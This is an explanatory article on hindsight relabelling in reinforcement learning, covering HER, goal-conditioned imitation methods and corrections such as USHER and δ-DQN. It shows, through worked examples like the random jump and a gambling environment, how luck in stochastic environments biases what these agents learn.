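# Hindsight relabelling in stochastic environments: why it has no optimality guarantee and why it still works

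## What hindsight relabelling is and how agents learn from it

Hindsight relabelling is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. It trains the agent on a record of its own behaviour, treating whatever that behaviour achieved as if it had been the goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so a learner can still use them to learn how to hit that spot.

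The idea is older than that paper. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, trace it to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. It is now routine, and Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, call hindsight experience replay "the ubiquitous method" for goals that an agent either reaches or doesn't. Relabelling has also spread to systems built on language models. *AgentHER* (2026) takes a language-model agent's failed run, gives it a new written goal that the run did satisfy, and adds the pair to the training data only if two other language models each judge the run a successful demonstration. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies relabelling to robots that take instructions in words. When the robot fails at a task it cannot yet do, it trains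 on whatever tasks the failed attempt happened to complete.

How well any of this works depends on how much luck the environment contains. Seeing why takes a little vocabulary.

### States, actions and values

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent observes the state *s* of its environment and chooses an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent may receive a numerical reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The environment's transition kernel, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this is a simplification, because it assumes that the agent's observation reveals the whole state.

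An environment is deterministic if the current state and action always fix the next state, as with a light switch (Blier and Ollivier, 2021, *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*). Otherwise it is stochastic, as with a roulette wheel. Hidden information can also make an environment stochastic from the agent's point of view. The order of a shuffled pack is fixed before the deal, but a player who cannot see it can only predict the next card with some probability. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) lists driving a car, having a conversation and navigating an unknown environment as tasks that are stochastic in one of these two senses.

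A trajectory is the record of states, actions and rewards from one run, or episode. Its return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. (Andrychowicz and colleagues set γ to 0.98.) The agent needs a policy with a high expected return, and a large class of methods gets there by estimating Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a given policy. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

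Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action *a′* in the next state. Because the next state is random, E denotes an average over the possible next states, weighted by the transition kernel.

An agent that does not know the kernel cannot compute that average, so Q-learning works from samples. For a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), the Bellman update moves the agent's current estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The only data it needs is the transition, so it does not matter why the agent took action *a* or whether it would take the same action today. Methods with this property are called off-policy. They can learn from a replay buffer, which is a store of old experience, even if a different rule, the behaviour policy β, produced that experience.

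Finally, a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) takes a goal *g* as input alongside the state, so one trained network can pursue many goals. The Q-value likewise becomes Q(s, a, g). The simplest reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step. If the episode stops on arrival, Q(s, a, g) is the chance of reaching *g*, discounted for the time it takes. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, interpret Q-values in much the same way, and they point out that with such a reward nobody has to design a measure of progress for each new task. However, the reward is sparse, meaning that it is 0 at almost every step.

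### The problem that relabelling solves

Andrychowicz and colleagues built a small task that shows why sparse reward makes learning hard. The state is a row of *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and an action flips one of them. Each episode has a random starting row and a random target row, and it lasts *n* steps, which is enough to correct every bit. A person would simply flip the bits that differ, but an untrained agent must learn to do so from a reward that depends only on whether the whole row matches the target.

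There are 2ⁿ possible rows, and an episode of *n* flips visits at most *n* + 1 of them. With 13 bits, an agent that flips at random reaches its target in at most one episode in 585. With 40 bits, it does so in at most about one in 27 billion. Until the agent reaches a target, all its rewards are the same, so it cannot learn from them which flips are good.

A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network holding the Q-values, solved the task only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, the same method easily solved it up to 50 bits, where there are about a thousand trillion rows. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) describes a similar test with a different learning method. With 8 bits, agents without hindsight also ended up with excellent policies. One of the hindsight agents got there more than 400 training batches sooner, though its policy then got worse with further training.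 With 16 bits, hindsight gave stable and efficient learning. Relabelling therefore mostly saves time on small problems, but on large ones the agent may not learn at all without it.

Other remedies don't help much here. A bonus for visiting new states fails because there are far too many states to visit. A shaped reward, which gives the agent credit for getting closer to the target, would work in the bit-flipping example, but someone has to know what "closer" means in each new problem. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tried simple distance-based rewards on three simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent failed all three, with or without relabelling.

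Relabelling relies on the fact that every trajectory reaches some state. An episode that missed its target still ended on some row of bits, and it demonstrates how to reach that row.

### Relabelling for value learning

In an example with three bits, the agent starts at 000 with the goal 111. It flips bit 1, then bit 3, then bit 1 again, and ends at 001.

| Step | State | Action | Next state | Reward, goal 111 | Reward, goal 001 | Update target, goal 001 |
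|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | flip bit 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.9604 |
| 2 | 100 | flip bit 3 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 101 | flip bit 1 | 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Hindsight experience replay (HER) first stores the three transitions as they happened, with the goal 111 and no reward. It then picks a goal that the trajectory reached, here the final row 001, recomputes the reward of each step for that goal, and stores a second copy. The states and actions stay the same, which Andrychowicz and colleagues justify by noting that the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. Training then draws transitions from the buffer at random and makes ordinary Q-learning updates.

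Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each update sets an estimate equal to its target. For the goal 111, every target is 0 + 0.98 × 0 = 0, so no estimate changes. For the goal 001, the last step's target is 1. After that update, the target for the step before it is 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, and the first step's target is then 0 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead gave a reward of −1 for each step that didn't reach the goal and 0 for reaching it, but this ranks actions in the same order as rewards of 0 and 1 do, as long as the episode stops at the goal.

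These numbers are the true Q-values. An agent that learns Q-values can do better than the trajectories in its buffer. Flipping bit 1 first was a detour, since flipping bit 3 would have reached the goal at once. If another trajectory contains that direct flip from 000, the flip gets a Q-value of 1 for the goal 001. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value will then flip bit 3 instead of bit 1, whose Q-value is 0.9604.

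As Matthews and colleagues explain, HER assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that there is a function that returns the goal a given state achieves. A goal need not be a complete state. In the robot-arm tasks, the goal is a position for a box or puck, within some tolerance, and the function reads the object's position from the state.

Which goal to substitute is a matter of choice. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules on the robot arm:

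- *final*: the last state of the episode;
- *future*: *k* random states from later in the same episode than the transition in question;
- *episode*: *k* random states from anywhere in the same episode;
- *random*: *k* random states from the whole of training so far.

For the first flip in the table, the *future* rule could pick 100, 101 or 001. In the experiments, every rule except *random* gave nearly perfect results at pushing a box and at picking one up. Sliding was harder, because the arm has to hit a puck so that it stops at a spot beyond the arm's reach. Only *future* came close to perfect on that task, with *k* at 4 or 8. Performance fell when *k* was above 8, because the relabelled copies left too small a share of transitions with their original goals.

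### Relabelling for imitation

The second family of methods doesn't use Q-values. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) describes the procedure these methods share. A behaviour policy collects trajectories. Each state is labelled with the outcome it achieved, and each recorded action is labelled with some outcome that came later. A policy then learns to predict the action from the state and that later outcome. This is outcome-conditioned imitation, which the paper calls "behavioral cloning".

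Let *z* be the outcome recorded in the label. Training maximises the sum of log π(a | s, z) over the recorded examples, which raises the probability the policy gives to the actions the agent took. The formula contains no reward and no maximum over actions. With enough data and a flexible enough network, π(a | s, z) approaches the fraction of times the agent took *a* among the recorded visits to *s* that led to *z*.

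In goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), the version Ghosh and colleagues proposed, each label is a later state and the number of steps it took to get there. The three-bit trajectory yields six examples. Three pair the first action, flipping bit 1 from 000, with the labels 100 after one step, 101 after two and 001 after three. Two are for the second action and one is for the third. At test time the user enters the desired goal, say 111, and the number of steps left, and the agent takes the action that the trained policy predicts. Ghosh and colleagues chose supervised learning because it is simpler and more stable than estimating Q-values.

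The training data now includes the detour as something to copy. This is defensible for GCSL, because Ghosh and colleagues count an episode as a success if the agent is at the goal when the episode ends, with no credit for speed. Flipping bit 1 is a fine first move if the aim is to be at 001 after exactly three steps. This defence doesn't apply to a method that leaves out the step count.

The six examples also omit the fact that the agent was trying for 111 and failed, whereas HER keeps a copy of the transitions under the original goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) treats this omission as the central limitation of GCSL, because the failure was evidence that the actions did not suit the goal.

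The label can equally well be a return. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving the agent rewards as commands, of the form "get so much reward within so much time", and training it on past behaviour that happens to fit them. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. They illustrate it with an environment of four states. In the first state, action *a₁* pays 2 and leads to a second state, where the only move costs 1. Action *a₂* pays 1 and ends the episode. An agent that has recorded every possible trajectory can then look up what to do in the first state:

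- for a return of 2 in one step, take *a₁*;
- for a return of 1 in one step, take *a₂*;
- for a return of 1 in two steps, take *a₁*.

In larger problems, a neural network replaces the lookup. After each step of an episode, the agent subtracts the reward from the return it still has to collect and reduces the number of remaining steps by one. Between rounds of training, it gathers new episodes under slightly ambitious commands. The algorithm draws the desired return from the range between the mean return of the best episodes so far and one standard deviation above that mean.

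*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) learns from a fixed dataset and labels each step with the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end. The model is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It reads returns-to-go, states and actions as one long sequence and predicts the next action. At test time the user sets a target return, such as an expert's, and each reward is again subtracted from the target as it arrives. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, examines how much of this design is necessary. Its method needs only a small feedforward network and has two forms, RvS-G for goals and RvS-R for rewards.

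| Algorithm | Described by | How it learns | Label | New data between rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER | Andrychowicz and colleagues | Q-values | Final state, or a later state of the same episode | Yes |
| GCSL | Ghosh and colleagues | Imitation | A later state and the number of steps to it | Yes |
| Upside-down RL | Srivastava and colleagues | Imitation | Return and the number of steps to collect it | Yes |
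| Decision Transformer | Chen and colleagues | Imitation | Return-to-go | No |
| RvS | Emmons and colleagues | Imitation | A later state (RvS-G), or the average reward per step over the rest of the episode (RvS-R) | No |

A method can also combine the two families. Lei and colleagues' method learns Q-values from relabelled goals and adds an imitation term that pulls the policy towards recorded actions.

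### The gambler who won

In the three-bit example, a bit changes whenever the agent flips it, so a route that worked once will work again. Paster and colleagues say this is why imitation succeeds in deterministic environments. The people who devised these methods knew that chance was a complication. Schmidhuber starts with the deterministic case and deals with randomness separately, remarking that "a few lucky past experiences" might mislead the agent. Srivastava and colleagues say that their way of testing an agent assumes it can repeat returns like those it has seen, and that this assumption fails in some stochastic environments. Blier and Ollivier proved that HER's updates are sound in deterministic environments but can overrate risky actions in stochastic ones.

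Suppose an agent bets at a casino every night and loses more often than it wins. Relabelling by return correctly labels the winning nights with a high return and the losing nights with a low one. When a user then asks the trained agent for a high return, it copies what it did on the winning nights, so it bets, even though betting usually loses.

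## Relabelled goals in value learning: how luck enters the estimates

The problem in the gambler example comes from copying actions. HER instead estimates what each action leads to and picks the best one, but luck can still distort its estimates. Q-learning averages over sampled next states, and this average is right only if each next state appears as often as its probability under the transition kernel implies, but relabelling changes those frequencies.

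### How the choice of goal changes the odds

Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that the goal does not influence the environment's response. This is true of a goal fixed before the episode, but HER picks its substitute goal afterwards, from states the trajectory went on to visit, and those states depend on how the environment responded. The stored transitions labelled with goal *g* will therefore include too many whose next state happened to be a good place from which to reach *g*.

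Bayes' rule gives the size of the distortion:

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

The left side is the frequency of next state *s′* among copies labelled *g*. On the right, P(g | s′) is the chance that a trajectory continuing from *s′* ends up labelled *g*, and P(g | s, a) is the average of that chance over the next states the action can lead to. A next state that is twice as likely as average to lead to *g* therefore appears twice as often as it should. In *USHER*, Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved a fuller form of the relation, in which the chances also depend on the goal the agent was actually pursuing and the number of steps left in the episode.

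One of their test environments is a grid with a short path to the goal across a risky square, which stops the robot 75% of the time. Suppose that a robot that gets across goes on to reach the goal 80% of the time, while a stopped robot never does. The average chance of reaching the goal is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the share of successful crossings among copies labelled with the goal is 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 1. Every such copy shows a robot that got across, so the 75% risk is missing from the data. The error is smaller when the hazard is milder. If the square only slowed the robot, cutting its chance of reaching the goal from 80% to 40%, the share of crossings without a slowdown would be 40% instead of the true 25%.

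The error disappears when the next state is certain. Only one *s′* can follow the action, so the average P(g | s, a) equals P(g | s′) and the fraction is 1. All other next states have probability 0 whether or not we condition on the goal. Knowing which goal the trajectory reached therefore adds no information about the next state beyond what the state and action provide.

Bias-Corrected HER, an earlier correction, calculates weights for the relabelled samples. Its proof assumes that the next state is independent of the relabelled goal once the state and action are known. Schramm and colleagues point out that HER violates this assumption, so they consider the derivation wrong.

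### The random jump

Blier and Ollivier construct an environment in which the error is as bad as possible. They start with any environment that has a finite number of states, say ten, and add one action that the agent can take in any state. This action sends the agent to one of the ten states at random and keeps it there for the rest of the episode.

For a goal other than the current state, this jump succeeds one time in ten. With a reward of 1 on arrival, its true Q-value is 0.1. Now suppose that the agent trains only on relabelled goals. After a jump, the only state left to use as a label is the one where the agent landed. Every copy of a jump labelled *g* is thus a jump that landed on *g*, and the learned value is 1, which is ten times too high. (Blier and Ollivier pay the reward at every step the agent spends at the goal. With γ = 0.98 the learned value is then 49 and the true one 4.9,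 so the ratio is the same.)

HER also keeps copies with the original goals, and these include the failures. Let ρ be the share of copies that carry a relabelled goal. If the original goals are spread evenly over the ten states and the agent jumps equally often whatever its goal, the learned value is

ρ × 1 + (1 − ρ) × 0.1

Whether this leads to bad behaviour depends on the agent's alternatives. A route that is certain to reach the goal in *n* steps is worth 0.98ⁿ⁻¹, so the jump's overestimated value exceeds that of any such route that is long enough.

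| Share of relabelled copies | Learned value of the jump | Certain routes that look worse than the jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 115 steps or more |
| Half | 0.55 | 31 steps or more |
| 4 in 5 (*k* = 4) | 0.82 | 11 steps or more |
| 8 in 9 (*k* = 8) | 0.90 | 7 steps or more |
| All | 1.00 | 2 steps or more |

If the ten states form a row, no route is longer than nine steps. An agent with *k* = 4 would then overrate the jump eightfold but still walk to its goal. With *k* = 8, it would jump whenever the goal was seven or more steps away, and those jumps would fail nine times in ten.

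Mixing in original goals helps less if the agent's behaviour differs between goals. Suppose it avoids the jump when pursuing *g* but still jumps when pursuing other goals. Some of those jumps land on *g* by luck and are relabelled as successes, while the agent records no new failures with *g* as the original goal. The estimate for *g* then drifts up towards 1 until the agent tries the jump again while pursuing *g*.

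### When HER's updates are sound

Blier and Ollivier generalised the example into a theorem. It applies to any finite environment with the jump added, provided the agent's exploration tries every action and visits every state under every goal. If HER converges, its Q-values overestimate the value of the jump for every goal and from every state in which the agent is not already frozen.

In their proof, a frozen agent always stays where it is, so its next state is certain and HER learns the values of frozen states correctly. For the jump, the original goals contribute all ten landing states equally, while the relabelled goals add extra copies of the one landing state that matches the goal. That state therefore makes up more than a tenth of the data, however few goals are relabelled, and the learned value is too high by the same factor. The theorem covers the value of the jump, but not whether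 the agent will prefer it. Blier and Ollivier tested this on a four-dimensional torus, where an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other, with relabelled goals in 80% of the samples. Once they added the jump, HER learned to choose it every time.

Their second theorem covers deterministic environments. If the agent can get from any state to any other and its exploration tries every action, then HER's average update points towards the correct Bellman target. In a finite environment, HER can settle only on the true Q-values. This follows from the cancellation shown above. Relabelling changes how often each combination of state, action and goal appears in the data, but the next state for each combination is still correct. Uneven updates do no harm to a table of values as long as every entry gets some, which the conditions on reachability and exploration ensure.

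The theorem describes only the average update, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will converge, and it applies only to updates that look one step ahead. These limits explain most of the "bias" that several papers report in HER on deterministic tasks.

### Biases that need no luck

Manela and Biess (2019), in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, start with the example of a footballer who misses the ball at a penalty kick. The ball stays where it was, and HER relabels the kick as a successful attempt to put it there. Similarly, a robot arm that never touches its box produces a long series of "successes" at leaving the box alone. They also describe a version of the bit-flipping task with a useless extra action, which changes no bits and ends the episode but always looks successful after relabelling.

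Chance plays no part in these examples, and their labels are correct, since doing nothing does keep the agent where it is. But too many of them can distort a neural network's estimates, because the network has to generalise from the goals in its training data to the goals it will be given later. If most of its examples reward inaction, it is liable to rate inaction highly for other goals too. The remedy is a filter that discards a relabelled sample if the goal already held before the action.

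Manela and Biess tested the filter on three simulated ball-throwing tasks, with 15 training runs for each method. In half the episodes the ball started on the ground or elsewhere within reach, so the agent had to pick it up first. Plain HER had a success rate near zero on all three tasks, and the filter raised it on each. A second change, which favours substitute goals that resemble the real ones and that the agent has rarely practised, raised it further. The unfiltered agents performed far worse than the filtered ones but mostly gave their starting positions higher Q-values. The filter therefore corrects an overestimate, but it would do nothing about the random jump, because a lucky jump lands on a goal that did not hold beforehand and so passes the filter.

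Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, give another explanation. A relabelled copy pairs the recorded action with a goal the agent was not pursuing. The agent would probably have chosen a different action for that goal, so they argue that the copy makes the recorded action look more likely than it is. Their method makes the rewards on relabelled copies numerically larger than those on real transitions, which pushes the policy towards the actions in the copies.

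They tested this on two simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm touches a target, and in Finger, an arm flicks a spinner into position. Each agent trained for 2,000 cycles of 16 episodes, and the results are averages over five random seeds. Agents with larger rewards on the relabelled copies learned fastest, and agents with smaller ones learned more slowly than plain HER. The pattern held for rewards of −1 and 0 as well as for rewards of 0 and 1, which suggests the overall size of the rewards was not the cause. In some experiments, plain HER caught up later.

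This is decent evidence that the method speeds up learning on such tasks, but the diagnosis is doubtful. One-step Q-learning requires only a record of what followed the action, whether or not the agent favours that action. The remedy also makes errors caused by luck worse. With *k* = 4, doubling the reward on relabelled copies would raise the learned value of the jump from 0.82 to 1.62, when the true value is 0.1. As Manela and Biess object, ARCHER treats all relabelled samples alike, so it cannot separate the misleading ones from the rest.

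Lanka and Wu's worry does become justified when updates span several steps. An *n*-step update adds up the next *n* recorded rewards and then adds an estimated value for the state that follows. Reward information then propagates back through the trajectory faster, which helps when rewards are rare. However, the target now includes the consequences of the later recorded actions, which the agent chose while pursuing a different goal.

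The bit-flipping task shows the effect. Suppose a trajectory goes 000, 010, 110, 010, 011, and HER relabels it with the final state as the goal. The first flip was good because one more flip would have reached the goal, so its true value is 0.98. A one-step update gets this right because it uses the value of the best action at 010 and ignores the fact that the agent went on to flip bit 1 and flip it back. A two-step update includes the first of these wasted flips. It uses the value at 110, which is two flips from the goal and worth 0.98, so the target is 0.98² × 0.98 ≈ 0.94. This is too low for the first flip because it includes the delay caused by the second.

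Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general formula. The shortfall is the sum, over the intermediate steps *i* = 1 to *n* − 1, of

γⁱ × [Q(sᵢ, the policy's action) − Q(sᵢ, recorded action)]

For *n* = 1 the sum is empty. For larger *n*, each term is usually positive because the policy aims for actions with high Q-values, so the targets tend to be too low, whereas luck tends to make them too high. Ordinary replay has the same problem, but its old actions come from earlier versions of a policy with the same goal. Relabelling changes the goal, which widens the gap between what the agent did and what it would do now.

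In Yang and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, performance fell clearly when *n* was large, and more so for a robot hand than for an arm that picks up and places objects. They offer two fixes. One takes a weighted average of the targets for 1 to *n* steps, with a setting that can give more weight to the shorter ones. The other learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate what the current policy would do, which removes the outdated actions but adds the model's own errors. On eight simulated tasks, both fixes needed less training data than HER.

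Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used only deterministic environments so that luck could not confuse the results. They split the error into a part that builds up on the way to the goal and a part that builds up at the goal. The second part arises when the episode continues after arrival and the agent has to stay put. Small errors in the value of staying then feed back into that value and spread to the values of all earlier states. To prevent this, Wu and Chen end the multi-step sum at the first goal state. For the first part, they train the Q-values towards the upper end of the observed targets (around the 75th percentile), reasoning that a high target indicates a good sequence of actions.

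They ran five seeds on each of six robot tasks, looking seven steps ahead, and on each of two grid worlds, looking ten steps ahead. Their method had a higher success rate than HER on four of the eight tasks and the same rate on the others. It was unreliable on the larger grid, where some seeds succeeded over 95% of the time and others about 30%. The percentile rule also depends on deterministic transitions. In a stochastic environment, a high target may only reflect a lucky transition, so an agent that trains towards the upper end of its targets would overrate gambles even without relabelling.

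### Removing the luck

To correct for luck, a method must restore the true frequencies of the next states. The simplest way is to choose the goal without looking at what happened next, but then the reward is sparse again. Blier and Ollivier avoided this by treating the reward separately.

They imagine shrinking the tolerance around each goal to nothing while scaling the reward up to compensate. In this limit the agent would never observe a reward, but the reward's average contribution to the update has an exact formula, so the agent needn't wait to see one. Their algorithm, δ-DQN, is easiest to follow for a finite set of states. After a transition from *s* to *s′*, it draws a goal *g* at random, independently of the trajectory, and makes two updates with learning rate η:

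q(s, a, s) ← q(s, a, s) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η × [γ max q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)]

The first line credits the goal at the agent's current state, which is always known. The second passes values back from the next state and contains no reward. Alone, the first line would raise its entry indefinitely, but the second line lowers it whenever the random goal is *s*. On average the two balance when *q* equals the true Q-value times the number of goals. Because *g* is independent of *s′*, the next states occur at their true frequencies. For the random jump with ten states, *q* settles at 49, which corresponds to the correct Q-value of 4.9.

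The drawback of δ-DQN is high variance. HER picks goals that lie ahead on the trajectory, so its updates carry useful information back along the route. The random goals in δ-DQN are mostly unrelated to where the agent is, and values spread no faster than in ordinary Q-learning. With continuous goals, the network must also represent values that are very large near the goal and very small elsewhere.

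Blier and Ollivier compared δ-DQN with HER and with goal-conditioned Q-learning without relabelling, using five seeds each. On the four-dimensional torus with the jump, HER failed and the other two learned. On a six-dimensional torus without the jump, δ-DQN learned, but Q-learning without relabelling failed because it almost never received a reward. HER was the most efficient method wherever it worked. Above 15 dimensions, δ-DQN failed and HER still learned. δ-DQN also made no progress at pushing a box with a robot arm, a task HER learns easily. This makes it a poor replacement for HER, as Blier and Ollivier acknowledge in listing its limitations. They thought that goals closer to the agent's path would help, but they saw no obvious way to use such goals without reintroducing the bias.

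Schramm and colleagues took up that problem with USHER, which keeps HER's goals and corrects for them afterwards. The natural correction is to weight each sample by the inverse of the fraction in Bayes' rule, so that over-represented next states count for less. But some next states never appear under a given goal, and no weight can restore a sample that isn't there. USHER therefore adds a small share α of goals drawn at random and uses the weight

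W = P(g | s, a) / [α P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g | s′)]

In the ten-state example with α = 0.01, a jump that lands on the goal gets a weight of about 0.1, and one that lands elsewhere gets a weight of 100. Failed jumps make up only 0.9% of the samples, but their higher weight brings the estimate down to exactly 0.1.

Weights of 100 make learning erratic because a few rare samples dominate the updates. Schramm and colleagues therefore limit the weights to a range around 1, and got the best performance with limits of roughly 0.77 and 1.3. They judged the remaining bias negligible in most environments once the limits were wider than 0.5 and 2. In a case as extreme as the random jump, either pair of limits would leave much of the bias in the weighted estimates.

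USHER has a second safeguard, which may explain why it still copes with the jump. Its Q-function takes two goals as input, the one that determines the reward and the one the agent was pursuing. HER's relabelling changes only the first. When the agent chooses an action, it uses the Q-values for which the two goals are the same. If goals are points in a continuous space, practically all the samples in which they match exactly have not been relabelled, so the targets for this case are correct even without weights. Schramm and colleagues also proved this, but they warn that a network learns from neighbouring samples too, so the bias could persist until the agent has gathered an impractical amount of data.

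USHER also has to learn the probabilities in the weight, and it needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. The extra computation made little difference to running time in the experiments, because simulation took up most of it. For most tasks, the results come from five training runs per method.

| Test | Source of chance | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | The short path stops the robot 75% of the time | Takes the short path | Takes the long, safe path |
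| Four-dimensional torus | Random jump, then freeze | Always jumps | Learns a successful policy |
| Simulated car | Noise added to the actions | Overestimates more as the noise grows | Suffers much less from high noise |
| Traffic light | The colour at the start of the episode | Runs the red light | Waits |
| Throwing robot | Wind in 50% of episodes | 55% success | 75% success |
| Wheeled robot, simulated | The fast route is unreliable | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
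| Wheeled robot, physical | The fast route is unreliable | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

The gap on the physical robot is too small to mean much with ten attempts each, but the simulated results all agree with one another. On three deterministic robot-arm tasks, USHER matched HER, so the correction seems to do little harm where there is nothing to correct. USHER also clearly outperformed a version of Blier and Ollivier's method on the simplest of the three.

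USHER's proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. This assumption fails for the throwing robot, because the wind is set at random once at the start and the agent cannot see it. USHER underestimated its chances of success there, though it still beat HER. The method has no guarantee in environments whose randomness comes from hidden information, such as the shuffled pack of cards.

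Unlike these agents, an agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try a doubtful action again. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression* that this makes the bias worse. Their method, GoFAR, does not relabel goals. Instead, it tries to match the distribution of states visited by an imaginary expert who teleports straight to the goal. It first learns a value for each state and goal from the dataset, then trains a policy to predict the recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to higher values than expected. In their experiments, GoFAR held up better in stochastic environments than the methods that relabel.

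## Imitating relabelled actions: what one round of training learns

Outcome-conditioned imitation copies recorded actions without searching for the best one. With unlimited data, a perfect learner copies each action at a frequency given by an exact formula.

### The formula for the imitated policy

Take all the recorded visits to a state *s*. There are two ways to calculate the share of visits in which the agent took action *a* and went on to achieve outcome *z*. Starting from the action, it is β(a | s), the share of visits with that action, times P(z | s, a), the share of those that led to *z*. Starting from the outcome, it is P(z | s), the share of visits that led to *z*, times the share of those in which the agent had taken *a*. That last share is exactly what a perfect learner predicts, π(a | s, z). Setting the two results equal gives

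π(a | s, z) = β(a | s) × P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues derive this formula for returns in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), and Eysenbach and colleagues derive it for goals. The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent's probability of choosing an action is therefore proportional to how often the behaviour policy tried it, multiplied by how often the outcome followed.

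This means an inferior action keeps some probability as long as it worked at least once. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example in which the better action hardly gains any probability. One action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the behaviour policy tries them equally often. When asked for success, the trained agent takes the better action 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%, although one could easily tell from the same data which action to take every time.

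The factor P(z | s, a) also depends on what the behaviour policy did afterwards. Eysenbach and colleagues show that when z is a goal, this factor is the behaviour policy's Q-value. An action that opens up an excellent route therefore gets little weight if the behaviour policy usually left that route later.

Imitation avoids the mistake that HER makes with the random jump. Suppose an agent in the ten-state example is one step from its goal, and the behaviour policy walked there half the time and jumped half the time. HER, trained only on relabelled goals, would value both actions at 1. The imitation formula uses the jump's true success rate of 10%, so the agent jumps with probability 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, and reaches the goal 92% of the time. This is still not optimal, because imitation weights each action by its success rate instead of always choosing the action with the highest rate.

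In a deterministic environment, the agent still achieves the outcome even if the trained policy leaves some probability on inferior actions. Suppose the label is a goal and the number of steps left, as in GCSL. An action gets positive probability in state *s* only if it has led from *s* to the goal in that many steps. Taking it again leads to the same next state, from which the behaviour policy has reached the goal in the remaining steps. The same reasoning applies at each later state until the agent arrives. In a stochastic environment, an action that has led to the outcome before may fail the next time.

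### The gambling environment

Paster and colleagues illustrate the failure with a gambling environment in which the agent chooses once among three options. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024), which reuses the environment, lists the payoffs. The last column below assumes 300 recorded runs, 100 for each option, with wins and losses in their expected proportions.

| Option | Payoff | Average payoff | Runs with a return of 1 |
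|---|---|---|---|
| Big bet | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 | 0 |
| Small bet | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 | 50 |
| Safe option | 1 for certain | 1 | 100 |

Suppose a user asks for a return of 1, which is the best average that any policy can achieve. There are 150 runs with that label, and 50 of them are small bets that happened to win. The agent therefore makes the small bet a third of the time and takes the safe option otherwise. On average it earns

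1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

The user asked for an outcome that was available every time but got a small loss. Other requests turn out worse. When asked for 5, the agent always makes the big bet and loses 5 on average. When asked for −6, it always makes the small bet.

Even so, Eysenbach and colleagues proved that after one round of training, the imitator does at least as well at achieving the requested outcome as a behaviour policy that ignores the request. In the gambling environment, random choice has a one in two chance of returning exactly 1, while an agent asked for 1 gets it five times in six. The guarantee covers only the requested outcome, so average return can still fall. An agent asked for 5 gets it half the time, compared with one time in six for random choice, but its average return falls to −5, from about −2.17 under random choice.

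### Why more data or a larger model does not help

The formula already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. With 300 runs, the share of small bets among those that returned 1 would vary a little around a third, and with 3 million it would be almost exactly a third. A larger network can only reproduce that fraction more closely. Paster and colleagues also found experimentally that larger datasets did not help. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that return-conditioned agents in general imitate lucky trajectories even when the data are infinite.

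Averaging the payoffs of each option in the data shows that the safe one is best. But relabelling gives the wins and losses of the same bet different labels. The 50 small bets that lost are labelled −6, so they count as good examples of how to get −6 and don't affect what the agent learns to do when a user asks for 1.

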